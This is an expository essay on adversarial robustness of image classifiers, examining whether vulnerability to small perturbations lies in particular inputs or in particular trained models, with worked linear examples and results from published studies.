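# Why some inputs are easier to attack than others: weaknesses of the input and weaknesses of the model

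## What it means for an input to be vulnerable

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "truck" or messages into "spam" and "not spam". In machine learning, a training procedure produces the classifier from labelled examples by adjusting many numbers, called weights, until the predictions mostly match the labels. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. With images, the alteration can be too small for a person to see. The description of such attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the condition that the classifier's answer changes while people still recognise the picture as a member of its original class.

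Some inputs need much less alteration than others to be misclassified. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) altered handwritten digits until a network classified them as different digits. The distortion in their printed examples ranges from 0.26% to 13.78%. They also asked how to identify vulnerable and resistant samples. The difference in vulnerability could come from the image, the particular network under attack, or patterns that every network trained on similar data comes to rely on.

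### Boundaries, budgets and attacks

An image is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The space for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is where regions of different classes meet. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that moves its point across the boundary.

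The length of a step depends on the norm used to measure it. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, however many coordinates change. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change an attack may make, measured in the chosen norm. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.03, or about 8/255, as the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10, which lets every colour value change by up to about 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. A budget like this roughly approximates what people can notice.

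In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. NIST includes the training data in that knowledge, but the attack Papernot and colleagues designed needs only the architecture and weights, which are enough to determine the model's decision boundary. An attacker can also use them to compute the gradient of the model's loss, which gives the direction in which changing the input increases the error fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every coordinate up or down by $\epsilon$ according to the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the input back within the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it.

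A transfer attack needs no access to the target model's internals. The attacker creates the perturbation on a surrogate model they control and then tries it on the target, which often works. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) restates the early finding that adversarial examples transfer between architectures and even between training datasets, and concludes that the vulnerability is widespread in deep learning systems.

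The main defence is adversarial training, in which the training procedure attacks the model at every step and trains it on the results with their correct labels. As a formula, with $\theta$ for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $S$ for the set of perturbations within budget,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L_\theta(x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, usually PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. According to NIST, adversarial training takes a long time and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs.

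### The minimal perturbation

The minimal perturbation of an input $x$ for a model $f_k$ is the smallest change that alters the prediction:

$$\Delta_k(x) = \min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_k(x+r) \neq f_k(x).$$

An input $x$ is more vulnerable the closer it is to the model's decision boundary. This definition includes inputs that the model already gets wrong, for which crossing the boundary may correct the error. Comparisons between models are cleaner on inputs that all of them classify correctly, and Yang and colleagues restrict their transfer test to such inputs.

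*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calls this number the robustness of the classifier at the point $x$, which makes it a property of the model, while *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) uses it to define the attackability of the sample, a property of the input. Both names are defensible because $\Delta_k(x)$ depends on both the model and the input. The definition alone does not show which of them accounts for most of the differences in its value.

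For deep networks, computing the exact distance is usually infeasible, so researchers bound it. Successful attacks give upper bounds, and certificates give lower bounds.

An attack gives an upper bound on the distance $\Delta_k(x)$ from an input $x$ to the decision boundary. If it finds an altered input $\tilde{x}$ with a different prediction, the boundary is no farther away than $\tilde{x}$, so $\|x-\tilde{x}\| \geq \Delta_k(x)$, as *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) explains. The boundary may be much nearer. The DeepFool attack approximates the boundary near the current point as flat, steps to the nearest part of it, and repeats until the prediction changes. This greedy method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report average perturbations about five times smaller than FGSM's on small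 networks. On GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.0019 of the image's norm, against 0.047 for FGSM. Part of that gap arises because they ran FGSM with one step size for the whole dataset, just large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images. Even so, the FGSM figures greatly overestimate the distance to the boundary.

A certificate proves that no perturbation below some radius changes the prediction, so that radius is a lower bound on the distance to the closest adversarial example. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) derives such a bound from a polyhedron around the input. If the closest adversarial example lies inside the polyhedron, its distance from the input is at least the distance to the nearest of a set of approximate boundaries. If it lies outside, it is at least as far away as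 the nearest face. The smaller of these two distances is a valid bound in either case. In use, certification gives a yes or no at a radius fixed in advance. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines a certificate this way, with the system relying on the prediction if the result is yes and abstaining otherwise.

Suppose a certificate covers an input up to radius 0.3 and the best attack succeeds at 0.7. The input is safe at a budget of 0.2 and vulnerable at 0.8, but its status at 0.5 is unknown. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls the share of correctly classified inputs whose status is unknown at a given budget the "certification gap". Heavy computation can sometimes close the gap. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) started from the output of a standard attack and used a solver, Reluplex, to search for the provably smallest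 perturbation. It tested 90 cases for each combination of network and norm, using ten images with nine wrong labels each, and the solver ran out of time on some of them.

Experiments that compare many images across many networks therefore mostly compare upper bounds. If an attack works badly on one network for reasons unrelated to the image, the image looks strong on that network and weak on the others. This seems to affect the ordering of inputs less than the distances, since Raina and Gales found rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.95 between the perturbation sizes from FGSM and from PGD. However, those two attacks are closely related and could fail on the same inputs.

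*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) summarizes the DeepFool results as showing that almost all test images lie very close to the boundary in common image networks. Comparisons between images are therefore mostly between short distances. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) goes further, claiming that the distance has no interpretive value in brittle models that have not had adversarial training, though it does flag vulnerable samples in robust models. The claim about brittle models seems too strong as a general rule. If different brittle models ranked inputs in the same order by distance, that ranking would be informative even if the distances were short.

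### A linear example

For a linear classifier the exact answer is a line of arithmetic. Let the model predict one class where $w \cdot x$ is positive and the other where it is negative. The boundary is $w \cdot x = 0$, the distance to it in the $\ell_2$ norm is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|},$$

and the shortest way there runs along the direction of $w$. Take two models with weights $w_1 = (3,4)$ and $w_2 = (4,3)$, both of length 5, and four inputs.

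| Input | Distance for model 1 | Distance for model 2 | Weak at budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 | for neither |
| b = (2, −1) | 0.4 | 1.0 | for model 1 only |
| c = (−1, 2) | 1.0 | 0.4 | for model 2 only |
| d = (0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.28 | for both |

For input b, for instance, $w_1 \cdot b = 6 - 4 = 2$, so the distance to the first model's decision boundary is $2/5 = 0.4$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, we divide by the sum of the absolute weights instead of the length of the weight vector. That sum is 7 for both models, so every distance shrinks by the same factor and the order stays the same. Changing the norm never reorders the inputs for a single linear model of this kind, because it rescales all of that model's distances equally. With other weights, the factor can differ between two models, so changing the norm can change which model an input is easier to attack on.

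All eight values of $w \cdot x$ are positive, so the two models give the same prediction on all four inputs and have the same accuracy. The inputs' average distance to the boundary is also the same for both models, but which of b and c is the weak one depends on the model.

### Attackable for one model, for several, or for one alone

Raina and Gales use two thresholds to sort samples by this distance. Sample $n$ is attackable for model $k$ if its minimal perturbation for that model is below a strict threshold $\epsilon_a$, and robust if it is above a larger threshold $\epsilon_r$. Samples in between are neither. Raina and Gales use two thresholds because people vary in what they can perceive, which makes any single cut-off hard to defend.

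They then consider a set $\mathcal{M}$ of models that an analyst has already examined, together with a new target model $t$ (their practical aim being to forecast which inputs the target will fail on). Writing $A_{n,k}$ for "sample $n$ is attackable for model $k$" and a bar for "not", the definitions are:

- The sample is attackable for the target: $A_{n,t}$. Nothing follows about the other models.
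- It is universally attackable over $\mathcal{M}$ if it is attackable for every model in the set: $A_n^{(\mathcal{M})} = \bigcap_{k \in \mathcal{M}} A_{n,k}$. When the target is included, $A_{n,t}$ must hold as well.
- It is attackable for the target but not universally: $A_{n,t} \cap \bar{A}_n^{(\mathcal{M})}$. At least one of the examined models resists.
- It is attackable for the target alone: $A_{n,t} \cap \bigcap_{k \in \mathcal{M}} \bar{A}_{n,k}$. All of the examined models resist.

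In the linear example, let model 1 be the examined model, model 2 the target, and $\epsilon_a = 0.5$. Input d is universally attackable. Input c is attackable for the target alone, and because there is only one examined model, it also counts as attackable for the target but not universally. The two definitions give different results for c if we add a third model, with weights (15, 8) of length 17, to the examined set. Input c lies 1/17, or about 0.06, from the third model's boundary, so it is attackable for that model too and no longer for the target alone. It is still not attackable for model 1, so it remains attackable for the target but not universally.

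Nothing about c or model 2 changed when the third model was added. Universality depends on the set of models, and adding models can shrink the list of universally attackable inputs but never lengthen it. Universality also depends on the threshold. With $\epsilon_a = 1.1$ and the original two models, b, c and d are all universally attackable, so the categories no longer show the disagreement over b and c, although the distances still do. The fraction of a dataset that is universally attackable means little unless the models and the threshold are also given.

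### Splitting the variation

One can avoid the threshold and ask how much of the variation in distance goes with the input. Statistics has a standard device for this, the two-way analysis of variance, which long predates adversarial examples and assumes nothing about them. Write each distance as

$$\Delta_k(x_n) = \mu + \alpha_n + \beta_k + \gamma_{nk},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_n$ is how far input $n$ lies above or below it on average across models, $\beta_k$ is the same for model $k$ across inputs, and $\gamma_{nk}$ is whatever remains. The remainder is the interaction: the part of a distance that belongs to this input on this model in particular. When every model has a distance for every input, the squared deviations add up exactly across the three sources.

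In the linear example, the overall average is 0.77. The input averages are 1.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.28, and their squared deviations from the overall average, each counted once per model, sum to about 1.29. Both models average 0.77, so the model term is zero. The interaction term comes from the four cells for b and c, which are each 0.3 above or below their input's average, giving a sum of squares of 0.36. The total is about 1.65, of which the input accounts for about 78% and the interaction for about 22%.

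A model effect means that one model's decision boundary is farther from all inputs than another's, as it should be after successful adversarial training. This effect does not change how the inputs rank by vulnerability. If vulnerability depended only on the inputs, the interaction between input and model would be near zero. If it depended only on chance features of each trained network, the input share of the variation would be close to what chance alone produces, and nearly all the variation not due to the model effect would be interaction.

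A large input share can also come from a flaw that the models have in common. If all the models in the table learned from the same data, they may have acquired the same flaw from it, which makes the same inputs weak for all of them. The calculation then attributes that weakness to the input. To tell an inherent weakness from a shared learned one, the table has to include some models that learned differently.

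The percentages also depend on the choice of inputs. Without the very robust input a, the input share in the example falls from 78% to about 40%, and the interaction accounts for about 60%. A few extremely easy or extremely hard images in a dataset tend to inflate the input share. When each input has only one measured distance per model, measurement error is counted as part of the interaction. Repeating an attack from random starting points can reveal the part of this error that varies between runs, but not the error from an attack that fails on one network every time.

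### A weak input and a transferable perturbation

If a perturbation within budget fools a surrogate and then transfers to the target, the input is weak for both models. But an input can be weak for every model even if no perturbation transfers, because each model may need a different one.

The input (0.3, 0.3) lies 0.3 from the boundary of a model with weights (1, 0) and 0.3 from the boundary of a model with weights (0, 1), so at a budget of 0.4 it is weak for both. The shortest attack on the first model lowers only the first coordinate, which has no weight in the second model. To fool both models with one perturbation, an attacker must bring both coordinates down to zero, which takes a step of length $0.3\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.42, and exceeds the budget. The input is still universally attackable because each model can be fooled within the budget, even though no single permitted perturbation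 fools both.

Yang and colleagues produced something close to this in real networks. They trained three small networks together on CIFAR-10, teaching each to correctly classify adversarial images made from the others. They then attacked each network on 1,000 test images that all three classified correctly. Only 3–6% of the adversarial examples that broke one network fooled another, compared with 60–70% for an earlier method of diversifying such a group. The individual networks did not become robust, and white-box attacks still succeed. As Yang and colleagues say, their method spreads the weaknesses out without removing them. The experiment shows that transfer can fall sharply while the individual weaknesses remain, but it is little evidence of how often this happens with ordinary training, because the networks were deliberately pushed apart.

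A perturbation can also be designed to fool only one network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked one network with an extra term in the attack's objective that kept the predictions of separately trained copies at the original label. The attack still produced the intended wrong label on the attacked network in 98% of cases. They call examples adversarial bugs if they exploit a blind spot of one particular set of weights and no predictive pattern in the data. The name describes the perturbation, though, and the unmodified image may be just as close to the boundary of every copy in some other direction.

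When an attack fails to transfer from a surrogate model, that is poor evidence that the target is strong on that input, because transfer also depends on the surrogate. NIST reports work that traces transfer rates to both the surrogate's complexity and the target's own vulnerability. To learn whether an input is weak for a given model, one has to attack that model.

### Independent of which models?

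An input's weakness is "model-independent" if it holds across some set of models, but authors mean very different sets. Four of them matter here, each wider than the one before. An input is universally attackable only if it can be attacked on every model in the set, so widening the set can only remove inputs that qualify.

The narrowest set consists of copies retrained with the same architecture, data and training procedure but a different random seed for the starting weights. Crawford and colleagues use four such copies as the reference for each network they attack. A weakness that disappears on retraining was an accident of one run, but one that persists could still come from the architecture, the training procedure or the data.

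The next comparison is between models with different architectures trained on the same data. Raina and Gales make this comparison with four families of image network. If the models agree on which inputs are vulnerable, the architecture is unlikely to be the cause, but the shared data could be.

The third sense covers all accurate classifiers, including those that nobody has built. Experiments on a sample of models cannot establish it, but an argument sometimes can. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ belong to different classes and lie a distance $s$ apart. Any classifier that labels both correctly must have a boundary on the line between them, so the minimal perturbation of $x$ is at most $s$ for every such classifier. This weakness follows from the task, but accuracy alone does not usually guarantee a shared weakness. For example, the two linear models above are equally accurate on their four inputs but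 differ over b and c.

In the widest sense, an input is vulnerable if a small change would alter how people classify it, as well as how networks do. A hastily written 4 that one more stroke would turn into a 9 is an example, and it is natural to attribute the weakness to the image. This sense fits poorly with the usual notion of an adversarial example, which people still classify as they did the original. Papernot and colleagues reported that human subjects still classified their altered digits correctly, so the digits' vulnerability to the network at that level of distortion did not come from an ambiguity that people shared.

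## The view that the weakness lies in the input

On this view, some inputs are easy to attack because they lie close to inputs from other classes. A photograph of a pale truck against a bright sky might be very close to some photograph of an aeroplane, and a classifier that gets both right has to place its decision boundary in the gap between them. A new architecture or training run can move the boundary within that gap but can't widen it. The strict form of this view is about distances between inputs, while a looser form is about how much evidence an image contains for its label.

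### Two inputs that cannot both be robust

Let $x$ and $x'$ have different correct labels and lie a distance $s$ apart, with $s \leq 2\epsilon$. Their midpoint $m = (x+x')/2$ is then within the perturbation budget of both:

$$\|x-m\| = \|x'-m\| = \frac{s}{2} \leq \epsilon.$$

For images, $m$ is the pixel-by-pixel average of the two pictures, which is also a valid picture. The classifier must give $m$ some label. If it gives $m$ the label of $x$, an attacker can cause an error by moving $x'$ to $m$. If it gives $m$ the label of $x'$, the attacker can move $x$ to $m$ instead. With any other label, both attacks work. So no classifier can be robust on both inputs at that budget, however it was trained. The argument holds in every norm.

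The argument leaves open which of the two inputs is weak. For any classifier that labels both correctly, the boundary between them ensures only that

$$\Delta(x) + \Delta(x') \leq s.$$

The task limits the sum of the two minimal perturbations, and the model determines how that sum is divided between them. One model may have its boundary right next to $x$, and another right next to $x'$. Strictly speaking, the weakness therefore belongs to the pair. To attribute it to one input, we have to look at all of that input's neighbours.

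### A conflict graph with five points

A conflict graph has one dot for each input and a line between any two inputs that have different labels and lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other. A classifier can be robust on at most one end of each line, so the inputs on which it is robust have no lines between them. For any set of inputs with no lines between them, some classifier is robust on the whole set, because it can give each member's label to everything within $\epsilon$ of that member without giving any point two labels. Robust error is the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified by moving them at most $\epsilon$, and its lowest possible value is the share of inputs outside the largest such set.

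In a hypothetical example, five inputs lie on a number line. $p$ at 0 and $r$ at 3 belong to class A, and $q$ at 1.6, $u$ at 6 and $v$ at 9 belong to class B.

| Budget | Conflicts | Lowest robust error | Inputs a best classifier gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | 0% | none |
| 0.75 | q–r | 20% | q or r |
| 1 | p–q, q–r | 20% | q |
| 1.6 | p–q, q–r, r–u | 40% | q and r, q and u, or p and r |

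At a budget of 0.75, the error is the same whether the classifier gives up $q$ or $r$. At a budget of 1, $q$ conflicts with both of its neighbours, $p$ and $r$. Protecting $q$ would cause two errors and giving it up causes only one, so every best classifier gives it up. This is the closest case in the argument to a weakness that lies in a single input, but a worse classifier could still protect $q$ by giving up $p$ and $r$.

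The classifier can leave $q$ open to attack without losing any ordinary accuracy. For example, it can assign B to inputs between 1 and 2 and above 4.5, and A to all others. It then labels all five inputs correctly when nobody attacks, but $q$ lies only 0.4 from a boundary.

With two classes, one can find the lowest error quickly by pairing off as many conflicting inputs as possible, with no input in more than one pair. Each pair forces at least one error, and by a classical theorem about graphs, the largest number of pairs equals the smallest number of errors. If each class has $k$ images and the largest number of pairs is $M$, the lowest robust error is therefore $M/(2k)$. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves a version of this result that covers whole probability distributions as well as finite sets.

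Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the method to more classes, where pairs alone are not enough. Three inputs from three classes can conflict pairwise even though no single point lies within reach of all three. A classifier that answers with probabilities can then be right half the time on each input, for an error of 1/2. If one point does lie within reach of all three, the probabilities at that point can sum to at most 1, and the error rises to 2/3. The general bound comes from a linear programme. Let $q_v$ be the probability that the classifier stays correct on input $v$ under attack, and $w_v$ the weight of that input in the data. Then

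$$1 - \text{lowest robust error} = \max_q \sum_v w_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_v \geq 0, \;\; \sum_{v \in e} q_v \leq 1,$$

with one constraint for each set $e$ of inputs from different classes that an attacker can move to a common point. At small budgets the larger sets hardly matter. On CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million three-way sets and 10 million four-way sets, and including them did not change the bound.

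### The bound on real images

Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They measured the distance between every image in one class and every image in the other, marked the pairs within twice the budget, and computed the best matching. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the bound was almost always zero on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST until the budget reached 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, and the lowest possible error is 50%. On CIFAR-10, the bound rose above zero only after the budget passed 0.2, more than six times the standard budget of 0.031.

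The $\ell_2$ norm gives a more gradual picture. Dai and colleagues computed the lowest robust error for the digits 1, 4 and 7 on three sets of images:

| $\ell_2$ budget | Full training set | 1,000 training images per digit | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |
| 4 | not computed | 40.83% | 39.87% |

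Strict conflicts do occur among these digits, and they become common once the budget passes about 3. They cluster where a person would expect. At a budget of 3, the pairs 4/9 and 7/9 had much higher forced errors than any other pair among the ten digits. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, birds and deer had the highest forced errors.

At smaller budgets the bound is far below the errors of real models. On CIFAR-10 it is zero at $\ell_2$ budgets of 1 and 2, where the best certified models that Dai and colleagues looked up had errors of 60% and 80%. Those figures overstate the models' weakness, because certified error counts every input without a proof of robustness as a failure. But the gap also appeared under an actual attack. When networks were adversarially trained on a three-class version of CIFAR-10, their error on their own training images did not fall much below 60% at a budget where the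 bound was near zero.

Dai and colleagues removed every CIFAR-10 training image that even the optimal classifier could not always get right at a budget of 3. Training on the rest raised the error from 57% to 64%. Both figures include the dropped images, which by itself would tend to raise the second, so the test is not clean. Still, it gives no sign that these images were holding training back.

### Ambiguous images

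In the looser form of the view, a blurred, dim or badly cropped picture may contain only slightly more evidence for its own label than for another. A small change could then change the prediction of any classifier that uses the evidence sensibly, even if no two images are within $2\epsilon$ of each other.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, measured this ambiguity with human judgements. They used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For an image $x$ with official label $c$, let $\eta_y$ be the share of people who chose label $y$. The label uncertainty of the image is

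$$1 - \eta_c + \max_{y \neq c} \eta_y.$$

The uncertainty score runs from 0, when everyone agrees with the official label, to 2, when everyone agrees on a different one. At 1, the most popular other label ties with the official one. If an input is officially labeled "cat" and 60% of people call it a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a frog, its uncertainty is $1 - 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7$. The score is calculated without a trained model, so it can plausibly be considered a property of the input.

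More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1, and around 2% scored above 0.7. The mean score was below 0.1 for all the images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for those that leading robust models misclassified, so the errors lean towards ambiguous images. However, an average of at most 0.23 means that no more than 23% of the errors can have scores of 1 or above. For at least three-quarters of the errors, people still chose the official label most often.

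Zhang and Evans then estimated how robust a classifier could be if its errors fell on images this ambiguous. A classifier's error region is the set of inputs it gets wrong. Every input within $\epsilon$ of that region is vulnerable, so the vulnerable share of the data is the share the region covers when expanded by $\epsilon$. Among regions that cover at least 8% of the data, the one that is smallest after this expansion sets an upper limit on the robustness of any classifier with at least 8% ordinary error.

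Earlier researchers computed this limit without using labels, so their search could return a region deep inside one class, where no sensible classifier would make mistakes. Zhang and Evans required the region to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17, which lowered the limit on CIFAR-10 from 90% to about 82% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The best model in their comparison reached 66%.

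The 82% upper limit applies only to classifiers that make at least 8% ordinary errors, on images at least that ambiguous. The search was greedy and may have missed a region that grows less, in which case the true limit is higher. Even if the estimate is correct, it doesn't explain the gap of 16 percentage points between the limit and the best model.

Their abstention test bears more directly on which inputs are weak. They let an adversarially trained classifier decline to answer on the 2% of images with uncertainty above 0.7. Its ordinary accuracy on the remaining images rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and its robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. These figures imply that the classifier was right on about 60% of the skipped images without an attack and about 15% under attack. Roughly a quarter of its correct answers on those images therefore survived the attack, compared with about two-thirds over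 the whole test set. So the most ambiguous images are much weaker than average for this model, even after accounting for its lower ordinary accuracy on them. But they make up only about 4% of all the images it fails on under attack.

### Measured distances between classes

The main objection to the strict form of the view is that images from different classes are usually much farther apart than $2\epsilon$. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020; not the group behind DVERGE) searched four image datasets for the closest pair of images with different labels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains nine classes from a large photograph collection. All distances are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

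| Dataset | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Two inputs can conflict only if the distance between them is at most twice the budget, which is listed in the third column. Even the closest pairs are farther apart than this, by a factor of about 1.5 on SVHN, between 3 and 4 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and about 18 on Restricted ImageNet.

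Yang and colleagues first removed a handful of images that appeared twice with different labels. One SVHN image was labelled both "one" and "five", and three Restricted ImageNet images were labelled both "cat" and "dog". No classifier can get both copies of such an image right, even without an attacker. These are true conflicts, but they are very rare and come from labelling mistakes.

When every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, labelling each point by its nearest class gives a classifier that is accurate and robust up to $r$. If an attacker moves an input by less than $r$, the input is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from all the others, so its label does not change. Ordinary network architectures can represent such a classifier. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks with access to the test images. The networks reached robust accuracies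 of 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10.

Those networks were trained with the answers, so they show that a robust classifier exists but not how to learn one. When the same group trained networks on the CIFAR-10 training images alone, a network trained with one of their best methods resisted attack on about 91% of the training images but only 49% of the test images. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives a reason for such a gap in a simple setting. Any linear classifier that separates the classes is enough for ordinary accuracy, but when only one is perfectly robust, the learner needs examples close to the edges of the two classes to find it, and the number of examples needed grows with the dimension.

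Some datasets are less well separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports on 13 other datasets, of which eight were fully separated. In the other five, removing the conflicting points left between 68% and 97% of the data. A dataset could count as separated even if the gap between classes was only 0.00002, which is too small to protect against an attack of realistic size.

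### What the distances rule out

For the four image datasets, the measurements rule out the claim that conflicts between known images force most of the failures at the usual budgets. Yang and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that labelled 93.81% of the test images correctly, but none of them under attack at a budget of 0.031. Yet no test image was closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. That gap left room for a decision boundary much farther than 0.031 from the test images, but the network's boundary was within 0.031 of every test image it had labelled correctly.

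Even if this objection is right, some images have much nearer rivals than others, and those images could still be the first to fail on every model. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes how this might happen even when the classes are separated. An image can be far from other classes and still be closer to one of them than to the rest of its own class, so a classifier that learns from neighbours would tend to get it wrong. We cannot tell from distances alone whether real networks are weakest on these images, because the distance to a rival is only an upper limit on the minimal perturbation, which is far smaller for ordinary networks.

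The objection also provides little evidence about images outside the samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns every image a class could produce, but they measured only those in the datasets. The MNIST bounds in the earlier table suggest that this difference matters. At a budget of 3, the lowest robust error was 8.77% with 1,000 training images per digit and 10.98% with the full training set, as one would expect if a larger sample contains more close pairs. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives bounds from the geometry of each class's whole distribution, but nobody knows that distribution for photographs.

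In high dimensions, the classes in a sample can look perfectly separated even when robust classification is impossible. Suppose an input has 3,072 coordinates, like a CIFAR-10 image. The first is 0.48 for class A and 0.52 for class B, and the rest are random numbers between 0 and 1, unrelated to the class. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, even the closest pair from different classes would be about 0.9 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. But changing the first coordinate by 0.04 turns any input into an equally likely member of the other class. At a budget of 0.031, every input is therefore in conflict with an unseen one, and no classifier can get its robust error below 50%. Photographs are unlikely to be this extreme, since people generally still see a cat after a change of 0.031 per pixel. This evidence comes from human perception, because the measured distances cannot rule out such a case.

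## The view that the weakness lies in the particular model

The gaps between classes in common image datasets leave room for many equally accurate decision boundaries. On a second view, which starts from this fact, an input is weak because of where a particular model's boundary lies. An image's distance to the boundary depends on the trained model, unlike its distance to other images. If the training data don't determine the boundary's position, the details of the training run do, and a different run could leave different images exposed.

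### What the training data leave open

Even without an attacker, the training data do not determine every prediction. Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, describe how models with identical architecture, settings and training data can make different predictions on individual new examples. They reproduced this with very simple artificial data and a single nonlinearity in the model.

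An attacker has more freedom still, because an attack can change an image in ways that natural images hardly ever vary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, measured this variation with principal component analysis, which ranks the directions in a dataset by how much the data vary along them. On CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. On MNIST, the figures are 86 and 153 out of 784. The training images are nearly identical along the remaining directions, so they give a classifier little information about how to respond to changes there.

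Melamed and colleagues proved what happens in the extreme case, where the data do not vary at all in some directions. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons,

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(w_i \cdot x,\, 0),$$

and the sign of $N(x)$ gives the class. Training changes each weight vector $w_i$ only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to all of them keeps its random starting value. These leftover weights have no effect on natural inputs, which have nothing in those directions for the weights to act on. A perturbation in those directions does activate them. With high probability, one of length at most

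$$8\sqrt{2}\,|N(x)| \cdot \frac{m}{k} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

changes the prediction. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\ell$ is the number that the data leave unused, and $k$ counts the neurons that are active on $x$ and push the output towards the other class.

The proof requires far more unused dimensions than neurons. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, this condition fails once the hidden layer has more than eight neurons. The effect seems to extend beyond the cases the proof covers. In a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the distance from the test points to the boundary for both unrestricted attacks and attacks confined to the unused directions, but made almost no difference for attacks along the directions the data use.

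This is a very clear case of a weakness that comes from the random initialization, but it gives limited support to the idea that different runs expose different inputs. The perturbation has the same direction for every input, and only its length depends on $x$, through the output $N(x)$ and the count $k$. Two networks with unrelated leftover weights could therefore have unrelated perturbations and still rank the inputs in much the same order of vulnerability, if their outputs on natural data were similar.

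### Building a vulnerable classifier from a robust one

In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) assumed that a robust classifier exists and asked whether they could turn it into one that performs the same on natural data but fails under imperceptible changes. For a linear classifier, this can be done in a few lines.

1. Start with weights $w$, where the sign of $w \cdot x$ gives the class.
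2. Find a direction $u$ of length 1 along which natural images do not vary, so that (after centring the data) $u \cdot x = 0$ for every natural image.
3. Replace the weights by $w' = w + ku$ for some large number $k$.
4. On any natural image, $w' \cdot x = w \cdot x + k(u \cdot x) = w \cdot x$. Every score and every prediction is the same as before.
5. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is now $|w \cdot x| / \|w'\|$. As $k$ grows, $\|w'\|$ grows without limit and the distance shrinks towards zero.

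Suppose every input in the earlier linear example gets a third coordinate that is always 0. Changing model 1's weights from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 4, 12) then changes no prediction, but it raises the length of the weight vector from 5 to 13. As a result, the distances for a, b, c and d fall from 1.4, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.28 to 0.54, 0.15, 0.38 and 0.11.

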